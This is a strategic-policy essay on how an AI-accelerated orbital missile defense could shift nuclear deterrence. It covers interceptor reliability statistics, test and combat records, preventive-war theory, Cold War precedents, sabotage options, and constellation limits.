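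### Behind in AI but ahead in manufacturing

Pimpale thinks that slower progress in AI would favor China because of its stronger industry. If China started with twice the relevant industrial capacity and capacity doubled every year, a seven-month American lead would still leave China producing a third more. The United States would need a one-year lead to match China's output and a 3.7-year lead to pay for the cheaper interceptors.

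If China were the builder and led in AI, its larger industry would shorten the required lead to 1.7 years at $1.3 million per interceptor, or 4.9 years at $12 million.

Total manufacturing is a rough guide, though, because the two sides need different things. The United States has a huge advantage in launching satellites, but China wouldn't have to match that to respond. It would need solid-fuel motors, silos and anti-satellite missiles, none of which has to reach orbit, and it already makes all of them.

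The seven-month lead could also grow. Pimpale suspects that the leading AI companies stay close in capability mainly because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs, a leak that governments might stop. Better AI could also speed up the development of its successor. A rival that saw the gap widening could try to disrupt the leader's chip supply, corrupt its training data or sabotage its training runs. Pimpale thinks these methods would work only if the rival used them before the leader had finished training the systems it needed.

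## How sure a leader would have to be before relying on the defense

If a country built an orbital defense before its rivals could respond, its leader would still have to decide how to use it. Even a defense that worked badly could save lives if it were held in reserve and another country started a war. Relying on the defense means attacking or threatening a nuclear-armed rival in the expectation that no retaliation will arrive, which requires a defense that stops everything the rival launches.

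### What 99% leaves

Suppose a defense has a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 missiles, and each missile carries one warhead. If failures are independent, the chance that it stops all 100 is 0.99 to the 100th power, or 37%. Against 200 missiles, the chance of stopping them all is 13%.

The leader would also need evidence that the defense was that good. An interceptor with a true reliability of 99% would have a 5% chance of hitting 299 targets in a row, so about 300 straight hits would show with 95% confidence that its reliability was at least 99%. Showing 99.9% reliability would take about 3,000 straight hits. If the interceptor missed once, showing 99% with the same confidence would take 473 test flights instead of 299.

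| Missiles | Chance that none gets through at 99% | At 99.9% | Reliability needed for a 95% chance that none gets through | Flights without a miss to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.74% | 1,170 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.95% | 5,840 |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 99.97% | 11,700 |

Real test programs are far smaller. Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), an American system that intercepts shorter-range missiles, has the best record in the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021), with 16 hits in 16 attempts. That establishes a reliability of at least 83%. The 12-flight program assumed in the ten-year schedule would establish at least 78% if every flight succeeded.

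A builder that could afford the constellation could afford many more test flights. Three hundred tests would use 300 interceptors, about 1% of the 27,000, and 300 target missiles, which would cost $6 billion at $20 million each. At one flight a week, the tests would take almost six years, but the builder could run several at once.

The defender could also test interceptors singly and plan to fire several at each missile. Showing with 95% confidence that one interceptor hits at least 90% of the time takes only 29 straight hits. Two such interceptors would stop 99% of missiles, and three would stop 99.9%, provided that one interceptor's miss doesn't make the next more likely to miss.

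### Eleven hits in twenty tests

The existing Ground-based Midcourse Defense already depends on this shortcut. It has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, or 55%. With so few tests, the true success rate under the same conditions could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. To compensate for misses, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, according to the American Physical Society. At a 55% success rate, that would stop 96 to 98% of those objects if failures were independent.

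Even the number of successful intercepts is disputed. Lewis and Grego (2021), in *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests*, note that the Missile Defense Agency scores a September 2006 test as a hit, while the Pentagon's test office scores it as "no kill" because the interceptor struck only a glancing blow. In 2021 the agency claimed 12 successes in 19 attempts but listed eight failures, which would make 20 attempts. The figures fit if the agency counted a two-interceptor test as two hits and left out a failed 2004 launch that was not meant to end in an intercept.

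The tests were held under easy conditions. All the hits that Lewis and Grego list came from daytime launches, and in the one test they label a night launch, in December 2002, the kill vehicle never separated from its booster. According to the American Physical Society, the timing of every successful test let the kill vehicle see a sunlit target against a dark background. Only two tests used an ICBM-range target. The most recent hit, in December 2023, was against an intermediate-range missile, according to the U.S. Army.

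The system's last four tests, from 2014 on, all succeeded, and several earlier failures involved prototypes. But four successes in a row are only enough to establish a reliability of at least 47%. Alabama Today's *Missile Defense Agency announces a successful test kill of a ballistic missile* reports that the agency says the system is neither meant nor able to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

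### Interceptors that fail together

Many causes of failure affect more than one interceptor, so firing five with the same design flaw would waste all five. In 2010 a new type of kill vehicle failed both its tests, with guidance trouble each time, and did not hit a target until 2014. The Pentagon had deployed most of its interceptors before their design had passed an intercept test.

Suppose each interceptor misses 10% of the time, and a tenth of those misses come from something that defeats every interceptor sent after the same missile, such as an unexpected maneuver.

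| Interceptors per missile | Missiles that escape if failures are independent | Missiles that escape with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

After the second shot, more interceptors hardly help. To get below 1%, the builder has to find the shared cause and remove it.

A fault could also disable the whole constellation. A defense that works perfectly except for a 1% chance of failing completely would stop 99% of warheads on average, as in the first calculation, but the chance that none of 100 gets through would be 99% instead of 37%. So shared faults don't necessarily make a perfect result less likely, but they make the odds much harder to learn. Tests will eventually reveal a fault that appears at random, but some faults appear only in a real attack, when the software has to assign interceptors to 110 missiles at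 once or a hacker has altered the latest update.

The effects of nuclear explosions are the hardest to test. A rival could set off its first warhead high above the atmosphere, or design warheads to explode as an interceptor approaches. The American Physical Society estimates that a one-megaton explosion at 400 km would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km across, which would block many tracking radars. Its effect on infrared seekers is less well understood. The evidence comes largely from tests in the early 1960s, and a treaty has banned nuclear explosions in space since 1963.

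A full rehearsal is also impractical. To imitate an attack from Hami, the builder would have to launch 110 target missiles within a few minutes, in view of every rival's warning satellites. The targets would behave as the builder expected Chinese missiles to behave, and China could change its missiles afterward.

### What combat has shown

Recent wars have tested missile defenses far more heavily than any test program could. NBC News counted at least 1,372 missile attacks on the Gulf states in the first month of the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran, according to Breaking Defense (2026). JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) reports that American, Israeli and Arab defenses intercepted more than 90% of Iran's missiles and drones. JINSA is a Washington think tank that favors close US-Israeli military ties.

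The best published figures come from the United Arab Emirates, which detected 205 ballistic missiles in the first week and destroyed 190. Of the rest, 13 fell into the sea and two landed in the country (The National, 2026). If the defenders ignored the 13 because they threatened nothing, they stopped 190 of 192, or 99%. These are a government's wartime claims about its own performance, but even if they are somewhat inflated, it is no longer reasonable to say that missile defense can't work against a large attack.

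Stopping Iran's missiles is a different job from stopping ICBMs, though. Iran's missiles travel at about 3 km/s and ICBM warheads at more than 7 km/s. Patriot and several other systems intercept inside the atmosphere, where air resistance strips away light decoys. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* concluded that Israel's defense against an earlier Iranian barrage succeeded but could not be repeated for the continental United States. None of these systems hits missiles in the boost phase, and the only known shot from orbit, China's in October, may or may not have hit.

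The stakes are also higher with nuclear missiles. A country under attack has done remarkably well if only two conventional missiles get through in a week, but two nuclear missiles could kill two million people.

Combat has also shown how quickly an enemy adapts. In 2025 Russia changed the guidance software of its Iskander and Kinzhal missiles to make them maneuver more near the end of their flight. Ukraine's interception rate against ballistic missiles fell from about 37% in August to 6% in September, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in Army Recognition's *Russia upgrades Iskander and Kinzhal missiles to overwhelm Ukraine’s Patriot defense systems* (2025). According to RUSI's *Iskander*, the exact causes are unclear, and a month's figures can also reflect a shortage of interceptors. Israel's rate in its June 2025 war with Iran fell much less, from 90–95% at first to about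 86% overall, after Iran varied the timing and origin of its attacks (figures summarized in Newser's *Iran Got Better at Outsmarting Israel's Missile Shield*).

In 2026 Iran targeted the radars and communications that all the interceptors shared. The Jerusalem Post (2026) called the sensors the most vulnerable layer of the defense. A country fighting a long conventional war can learn from such setbacks and repair the damage within weeks. After a disarming strike, the defense would face one retaliation and have no time to learn or make repairs.

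### What simulation could replace

Simulation is the obvious way around the limits of testing, and AI should make it much better. A computer can simulate a million attacks overnight, including nuclear explosions and salvos that nobody could stage. AI could also play the enemy and search for the maneuver or launch pattern that does the most damage. Such a search should find problems like software faults and overloads.

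The United States is a long way from being sure enough to rely on such a defense. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports on weapons independently of the agencies that build them. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* says that nobody can fully assess the existing defenses without a detailed digital simulation of the whole system. The Missile Defense Agency was developing one, but removed the project's funding in fiscal 2024 and had not restored it a year later. Independent reviewers have not yet approved some of the models the agency uses, and rivals develop new threats faster than the agency can model them. Golden Dome's first large tests at least began with the right problem by checking software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

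A well-funded program with advanced AI could fix most of this. It would still need live flights to find out whether the simulation was right, and the number depends on how badly the simulation might be wrong. Suppose a million simulated intercepts give a reliability of 99.9%, but engineers see a 5% chance that the model omits something important. Real flights would reduce that doubt as follows:

- If the omission would cut reliability to 50%, five straight hits reduce the 5% doubt to about 0.2%.
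- If it would cut reliability to 95%, the same reduction takes about 70 straight hits.

The smaller flaw matters, because a defense with a 95% chance of stopping each missile has only a 36% chance of stopping all 20. Still, 70 flights is far fewer than 1,170, so a good simulation could replace most live tests.

This reasoning works only if the flights include whatever the model left out. If the omission is a Chinese countermeasure that no one in the program has imagined, neither the simulation nor the flights will contain it, and the 70 hits will not show whether the defense can handle it. An AI might imagine more countermeasures than a human team would, but the rival's AI would be looking for one that the first AI had missed.

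### Would one warhead be enough to deter?

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought calculations like these misjudged leaders. In *To Cap the Volcano*, a 1969 *Foreign Affairs* article, he wrote that analysts might treat tens of millions of deaths as acceptable, but that real political leaders would consider it a "catastrophic blunder" to make a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities. Ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". On this view, a rival could deter an attack without a high chance of retaliating successfully, because a few expected warheads would be enough.

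Bundy had seen leaders face this choice. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, his deputy Carl Kaysen helped prepare a study of a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range forces, which were then few and vulnerable. The study gave the attack a fair chance of success, but the Soviet weapons it missed might have killed millions of Americans. Kennedy never ordered it. During the Cuban missile crisis a year later, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen ICBMs and the United States had an enormous advantage. Bundy and five other former officials wrote in 1982 that this advantage had not been a critical factor.

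The Cuban missile crisis can also support the opposite conclusion. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy privately put the odds of war at between one in three and even, yet he imposed a blockade. He was evidently willing to risk an attack with many Soviet warheads when he thought the alternative was worse. The Soviet Union, which was the weaker side, withdrew its missiles.

Lieber and Press dispute a different part of the argument, the assumption that some warheads would survive. For their 2006 work, they modeled a surprise American attack on Russia's forces at peacetime readiness and found that it had a good chance of destroying all of them. The result held even if American weapons were 20% less accurate than expected, or if Russian silos were 50% harder. They also thought that even a modest missile defense might stop the few weapons that survived.

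*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) estimates that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80% chance by 2017. If two such warheads attacked each of 300 silos and failures were independent, about 12 silos would survive. But the 2006 result depended on surprise, including gaps in Russia's warning radars that Russia has since filled, and a first strike is at least as hard to rehearse as the defense.

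Mobile forces are supposed to survive such a strike. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued from historical evidence that these forces are much easier to find than most scholars believe. The US Navy successfully tracked Soviet submarines during the Cold War using seabed listening devices and its own submarines, and American intelligence put great effort into tracking mobile missiles, partly through their radio signals. Much of this was secret, so scholars debated for decades without this evidence.

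The usual counterexample is the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew some 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. American intelligence had studied Iraq's launchers far less than the Soviet Union's, so the comparison is a little unfair to Long and Green. But tracking most submarines most of the time is still far from destroying all of them in the same hour.

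Both sides could be right, since Bundy was describing what leaders will risk and the others were describing what weapons can do. A disarming attack becomes conceivable if the weapons are good enough to satisfy a leader as cautious as Bundy described. Suppose advisers tell a president that there is a 90% chance the first strike leaves no more than 20 missiles, a 95% chance the defense has no hidden shared fault, and an 82% chance that none of the 20 then gets through. Together, these give about a 70% chance of escaping retaliation. By Bundy's standard, a 30% chance of losing at least one city rules the attack out. Only a leader who believed war was coming anyway might accept that risk.

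### The same tests seen from the other capital

The rival has to judge the defense too, and it needs much less evidence to be alarmed. Suppose the new interceptor has 16 hits in 16 tests, like THAAD, and 20 of the rival's missiles would survive a first strike. The builder can be confident only that its interceptor is at least 83% reliable, and at 83% the chance of stopping all 20 missiles is 2%. The rival can't rule out a reliability of 99.9%, which would raise that chance to 98%.

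A cautious builder therefore plans on the low figure, while a cautious rival plans on the high one. The American Physical Society describes this habit among military planners, who have to look 20 years ahead and prefer to be overprepared. The builder couldn't easily reassure the rival by admitting its doubts, because a state preparing a disarming strike would also want to play down its defense. The rival also wouldn't know about shared faults that the builder had found and kept secret. It could see thousands of satellites and a string of successful tests, and would have reason to act against the constellation even though the builder might never trust it enough to rely on it.

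## The incentive to strike before the defense is finished

While the constellation is too small to stop a rival's missiles, the rival can attack the satellites, or the factories and launch pads that supply them, and still threaten nuclear retaliation if the builder hits back. This would be a preventive strike, which a state makes because it expects the balance to be worse later and would rather fight sooner. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) distinguishes this from a preemptive strike, which a state makes because it thinks an attack is about to come and wants to strike first.

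Strategists call a period of temporary advantage a window of opportunity and a period of temporary weakness a window of vulnerability. In the earlier example of a four-year build, the rival's window of opportunity is the third and fourth years, when it knows about the project but the constellation is unfinished. Its window of vulnerability is the next three years, until its response is ready.

### Four premises

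The argument for a preventive strike has four premises, and all of them have to be true:

- Power is shifting toward the builder.
- The shift will last.
- The builder can't bind itself not to exploit it.
- Striking now costs less than waiting.

A constellation that grows by thousands of interceptors a year would satisfy the first premise. The second, that the shift would last, is more doubtful. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that states are more likely to attack if they expect a shift to be permanent, and notes that Britain appeased Germany in the 1930s partly because it expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. Interceptors last about five years, and a rival with faster-burning missiles could undo the shift sooner. But if the builder could afford to keep replacing and enlarging the constellation, its advantage might last.

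Levy also expects fast shifts to be more dangerous than slow ones, because they leave less time to arm, find allies or reach a settlement. Drawing on the political scientist Dale Copeland, he adds that declining states are more likely to attack when only two great powers dominate, because they have fewer potential allies and less reason to fear that a war would leave them exposed to a third power.

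### Why the builder's promises aren't enough

The builder could promise never to use the defense for a first strike or blackmail. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows why a rival might attack anyway, even if both governments understood each other perfectly and neither wanted war.

In Fearon's model, states A and B repeatedly divide something of value, such as influence over a region. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first round and rises to p₂ from the second round on. Once A is stronger it will demand a larger share, and nobody can enforce an earlier promise not to. B does better by attacking in the first round if:

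δp₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

Here c is the damage war would do to B, measured in rounds of benefits, and δ is how much B values the next round compared with this one. When δ is 0.9, c is one round and A starts with an even chance of winning, B should attack if it expects A's chance to rise above about 57%. In this account, B fears the peace terms it would have to accept later more than it fears being attacked. For China, those terms might mean giving way over Taiwan.

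A nuclear war would cost far more than one round of benefits. Powell (2006) measures the damage as a share, d, of everything the two sides are dividing. If A's chance of winning rises by Δ and both sides care enough about the future, B attacks when:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war destroys 1% of the total, a shift of just over one percentage point is enough. If it destroys 20%, the shift has to exceed 25 points. If it destroys half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

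That is reassuring, but the formula assumes that war would be as destructive after the shift as before it. A disarming defense is supposed to ensure that a later war would do the builder little damage. Powell's more general condition covers this case by comparing the increase in what A could secure by force with the surplus, which is what peace preserves beyond what the two sides could get by fighting.

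Suppose the two sides are dividing a total worth 100 and a war today would leave each with 10, so the surplus from avoiding war is 80. If the finished defense would let the builder secure 95 by force, its position would improve by 85, more than the surplus. The rival can get 10 by fighting now but at most 5 by waiting, because the builder would no longer fear retaliation. If the defense were unreliable enough that the builder could secure only 60, peace would leave up to 40 for the rival, so the rival should wait.

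These scores are invented, and a government that valued the outcome of nuclear war at zero would never choose it. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) raises a different objection, that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the problem. Shooting down the first thousand satellites wouldn't stop the builder from launching more. A strike would be worthwhile only if it did lasting damage to the program or forced the builder to accept limits.

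### A rule for deciding

The rival's decision comes down to a simple rule. It should strike if:

s × q × D > C

In this rule, s is the chance that the strike works, and q is the chance that the builder would otherwise use the finished defense to disarm or coerce the rival. D is now the loss the rival would then suffer, not the delay it stood for earlier, and C is the loss the rival would suffer by striking, including from retaliation. If s is 0.5 and q is 0.2, D must be more than ten times C to justify a strike.

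A strike likely to start a nuclear war fails this test, because C would be about as large as D and s × q can't exceed 1. Sabotage with a C one hundredth of D passes if s × q is above 1%. A rival following this rule would therefore favor deniable measures with a small C, even if they will probably fail.

It also leaves out the rival's other options. If there is a chance r that new missiles or anti-satellite weapons would defeat the defense in time anyway, the left side becomes s × q × (1 − r) × D. The table uses illustrative values to show how the speed of construction affects the decision.

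| Build | Strike works (s) | Builder would use the defense (q) | Another response is ready in time (r) | D must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, no advanced AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50 times C |
| 3.3 years, both sides have AI and automated factories | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 33 times C |
| 3.3 years, only the builder has them | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 times C |

A slow build gives the rival more time to plan an attack, but also more time to develop other responses that would make an attack unnecessary. With a fast build, those responses are less likely to be ready, but a strike is also less likely to work, because the rival has less time to prepare and the builder can replace lost interceptors sooner. At 9,000 interceptors a year, the builder could replace 1,000 in about six weeks. At the 36,000 a year needed to fill the constellation in nine months, it could do so in ten days. Levy argues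 that strikes in general may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years.

The danger is greatest when the builder is far ahead of everyone else, its defense might work, and its rival has no other way to respond. Leaders may also take risks that are not justified under the rule. Levy cites evidence that people gamble more when they expect to lose something they already have, and gives Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as an example.

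### Four windows that nuclear powers let pass

The United States had the clearest opportunity. Until August 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its lead remained large for years afterward. RAND gives estimates of about 50 Soviet bombs in 1952 and about 1,000 American bombs by the summer of 1953.

Some officials wanted to use the advantage. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called on the United States to become an "aggressor for peace". President Truman, who had already approved a policy that renounced preventive war, rebuked him, and the Air Force removed a general who had told a reporter he was ready to bomb the Soviet Union's nuclear sites. President Eisenhower took the idea more seriously. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force them to consider whether they had a duty to future generations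 to start a war at the best moment. But in January 1955 he also approved a policy that rejected preventive war.

Moral objections and doubts about the result played a part. A Pentagon review in May 1949 concluded that the planned atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. Both presidents still kept open the possibility of preemption if a Soviet attack seemed imminent.

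Next, the Kennedy and Johnson administrations debated how to respond to China's nuclear program, as Burr and Richelson (2000) describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing it or sending covert paramilitary teams, and American officials discussed military action with Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001). In July 1963 Kennedy also had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting together.

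A State Department study argued against an attack by questioning how much a Chinese bomb would change. It predicted that China would go on supporting revolutions and probing its borders, and concluded that even intercontinental missiles wouldn't remove America's basic advantage. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits the study with an immediate effect on policy, though the title probably overstates one document's influence. In September 1964, Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. In terms of the rule, the study judged q and D to be low. That was right for several decades, since China kept a small arsenal until its recent expansion.

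By 1969 the Soviet Union felt threatened by China. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official in August how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. The United States didn't encourage the idea, and the Soviet Union didn't attack. Historians still disagree about whether it was bluffing. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to put their forces on alert, and they opened border talks in October, so the Soviet Union gained something from its temporary advantage without striking.

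The Soviet reaction to Reagan's missile defense program is the nearest precedent for a response to an orbital defense. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, said in March 1983 that the program was meant to disarm his country. The Soviet government then protested, offered a moratorium on anti-satellite weapons, worked on countermeasures and made limits on the program a condition of arms reductions. It did not need to attack, because the American defense was years away and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and many less drastic ways to respond. A rival facing a defense that takes 3.3 years to build might have none of these advantages.

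### How often windows lead to war

Historians and political scientists disagree about how dangerous windows of opportunity are. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But according to RAND's summary, Richard Ned Lebow's 1984 article *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* found that Germany had better opportunities to attack Russia long before 1914, and that domestic politics and concern for its reputation held it back. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow later compiled a list of wars since 1648 and concluded that great powers had fought far more often for standing than for security.

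Levy's position fits the evidence better than either extreme. He knows of no war in which fear of decline was enough by itself, but thinks it has contributed to many. Fearon says much the same about 1914, when fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk a war during a crisis over Serbia. A half-built constellation might similarly make a crisis over Taiwan much more dangerous.

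States have attacked preventively when the target was weak. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Neither had to worry about nuclear retaliation. RAND thinks a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state would usually have to destroy all of its nuclear weapons, but an attack on the constellation would leave the builder's intact.

A government can also see a window that doesn't exist. Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality". In the late 1970s, many American strategists expected that the Soviet Union would be able to destroy most American missiles in their silos from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived later in the decade. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how this fear shaped American weapons programs. Soviet archives later showed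 that American intelligence had greatly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union was never able to carry out such a strike. Outsiders could just as easily overestimate the reliability of an interceptor.

### Steps short of nuclear war

A rival could start with measures much less drastic than a nuclear strike. The table ranks them roughly by the risk of war.

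| Step | What it might achieve | Main drawback for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, publicity and diplomacy | Strengthen domestic opponents of the program | No direct delay |
| Export bans on materials and parts | Months of delay, or higher costs | The builder finds other suppliers |
| Cyberattacks and covert sabotage of factories | Months of delay, perhaps more if the damage stays hidden | Discovery could bring retaliation in kind |
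| Jamming or dazzling satellites | Disrupt tests | Reveals methods the rival may need later |
| Destroying one or two satellites | Show that the rival is serious | An open attack, with debris |
| Attacking hundreds of satellites | Set the constellation back by days or weeks | Likely war for a short delay |
| Conventional strikes on launch sites or factories | A year or more of delay if specialized plants are hit | An attack on the builder's homeland |

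China could apply some pressure by restricting exports. It refines most of the world's gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics and infrared lenses, and it banned exports of both to the United States for almost a year from December 2024. The builder could stockpile both metals, but a sudden ban might still delay production of infrared seekers.

Sabotage of physical equipment also has a precedent. The computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by early 2010. Iran soon replaced them. A saboteur might do better by introducing a subtle fault into interceptors, which are hard to test. But a fault the builder didn't know about wouldn't deter it from relying on the defense.

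The rule explains why a rival might move down the table slowly. Suppose sabotage costs 1% of D and has a 10% chance of stopping the program, while strikes on factories cost 30% of D and have a 50% chance. If q is 0.2 and no other response is available, the expected benefit of sabotage is 2% of D, twice its cost. The expected benefit of the strikes is 10% of D, a third of their cost. The strikes would be justified only if q exceeded 0.6, so a rival might turn to them if the builder began using the unfinished defense to make threats.

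Large attacks on satellites are a worse option than both, unless the rival is trying to open a brief gap in the defense for its missiles. Destroying the specialized factories would delay the builder longest, but nobody could see missile strikes on Florida or California as a limited response.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

A rival might sabotage the AI that makes a fast build possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that the expectation of sabotage can deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The steps they describe range from spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs to open attacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centers.

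Although the proposal's name echoes mutual assured destruction, it is a plan for preventive strikes. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas this proposal requires a state to act before it has suffered any harm. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's model to the same situation and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

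Critics of the proposal doubt that a state could tell how close a rival was to a decisive system, or that states could agree on when sabotage would be justified. A developer could also keep copies of its models and spread its computing across many sites, which could let it recover from sabotage within weeks. If both sides doubted that sabotage would work, the threat would not deter either of them, but attempts to carry it out could still start a war.

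These objections are weaker when the target is an orbital defense. The builder can't keep a backup copy of a booster factory, and rivals can see thousands of satellites going up much more easily than they can measure progress in a data center. Rivals would have to sabotage the AI early, though, because engineers could keep using the designs it had already produced. A government that waited until interceptors were in orbit would have missed its best chance to slow the program this way.

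A builder that expected sabotage would also have reason to disguise the project and finish it as fast as possible, which would leave less time for the diplomacy that might have made sabotage unnecessary. Van Evera lists rushed negotiations among the usual effects of windows.

### Limits on the constellation

Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to limit its own strength to avoid being attacked. For an orbital defense, the simplest limit is a cap on the number of interceptors. A constellation of 1,000 interceptors would have an average of four within reach of Hami, enough to fire two at each of two missiles. It might offer some protection against a few slow-burning missiles while leaving China's deterrent intact.

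The effectiveness of such a cap depends on how fast the builder could exceed it. Going from 1,000 interceptors to 27,000 would take almost three years at 9,000 a year, but less than nine months at 36,000 a year. An agreement would therefore have to limit factories and stored interceptors as well as satellites. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dealt with a similar problem by restricting large radars, which took years to build and were easy to see from space. Seeker and booster factories take time to build too, but they look much like other factories, so inspectors would have to go inside.

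Phased deployment would let the builder go further, in steps small enough for rivals to adjust. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when a large shift in power happens quickly, so spreading the same increase over many years should reduce the danger. The rival could use the time to put more missiles on trucks or submarines. A builder that wanted a disarming defense would refuse to phase deployment for this reason, since the defense might never become disarming.

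### Reagan's offer to share

Reagan acknowledged the problem in the March 1983 speech that launched his program, saying that defenses combined with offensive weapons could be "viewed as fostering an aggressive policy". Within days he suggested that a future president could offer the technology to the Soviet Union.

Reagan formally proposed the idea in a letter in July 1986. Both sides would limit themselves to research and testing for five years. After that, a side that wanted to deploy defenses would first have to offer a plan for sharing them and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks failed, either side could deploy after giving six months' notice.

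Reagan repeated the offer when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. Gorbachev said he couldn't take it seriously when the United States wouldn't even share equipment for dairies. He wanted the program confined to laboratories for ten years, Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

Gorbachev was right to doubt Reagan's offer to share the technology, even if Reagan meant it. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before any system was ready, and couldn't commit his successors, which is the same problem Fearon describes. A complete set of designs would also have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat the American version, so a later president would have had good reason to withhold some of them.

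Handing over working interceptors would avoid the broken promise, and with it the reason for preventive war, but it would give each side a reason to strike preemptively. Each side's interceptors could attack the other's satellites, and whichever side fired first might keep its own defense while destroying its opponent's. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first.

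Joint control might work for a small defense against third parties, with both governments able to see what the satellites were doing. But even modest cooperation has proved difficult. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a center in Moscow where their officers would share missile warning data, though it never opened.
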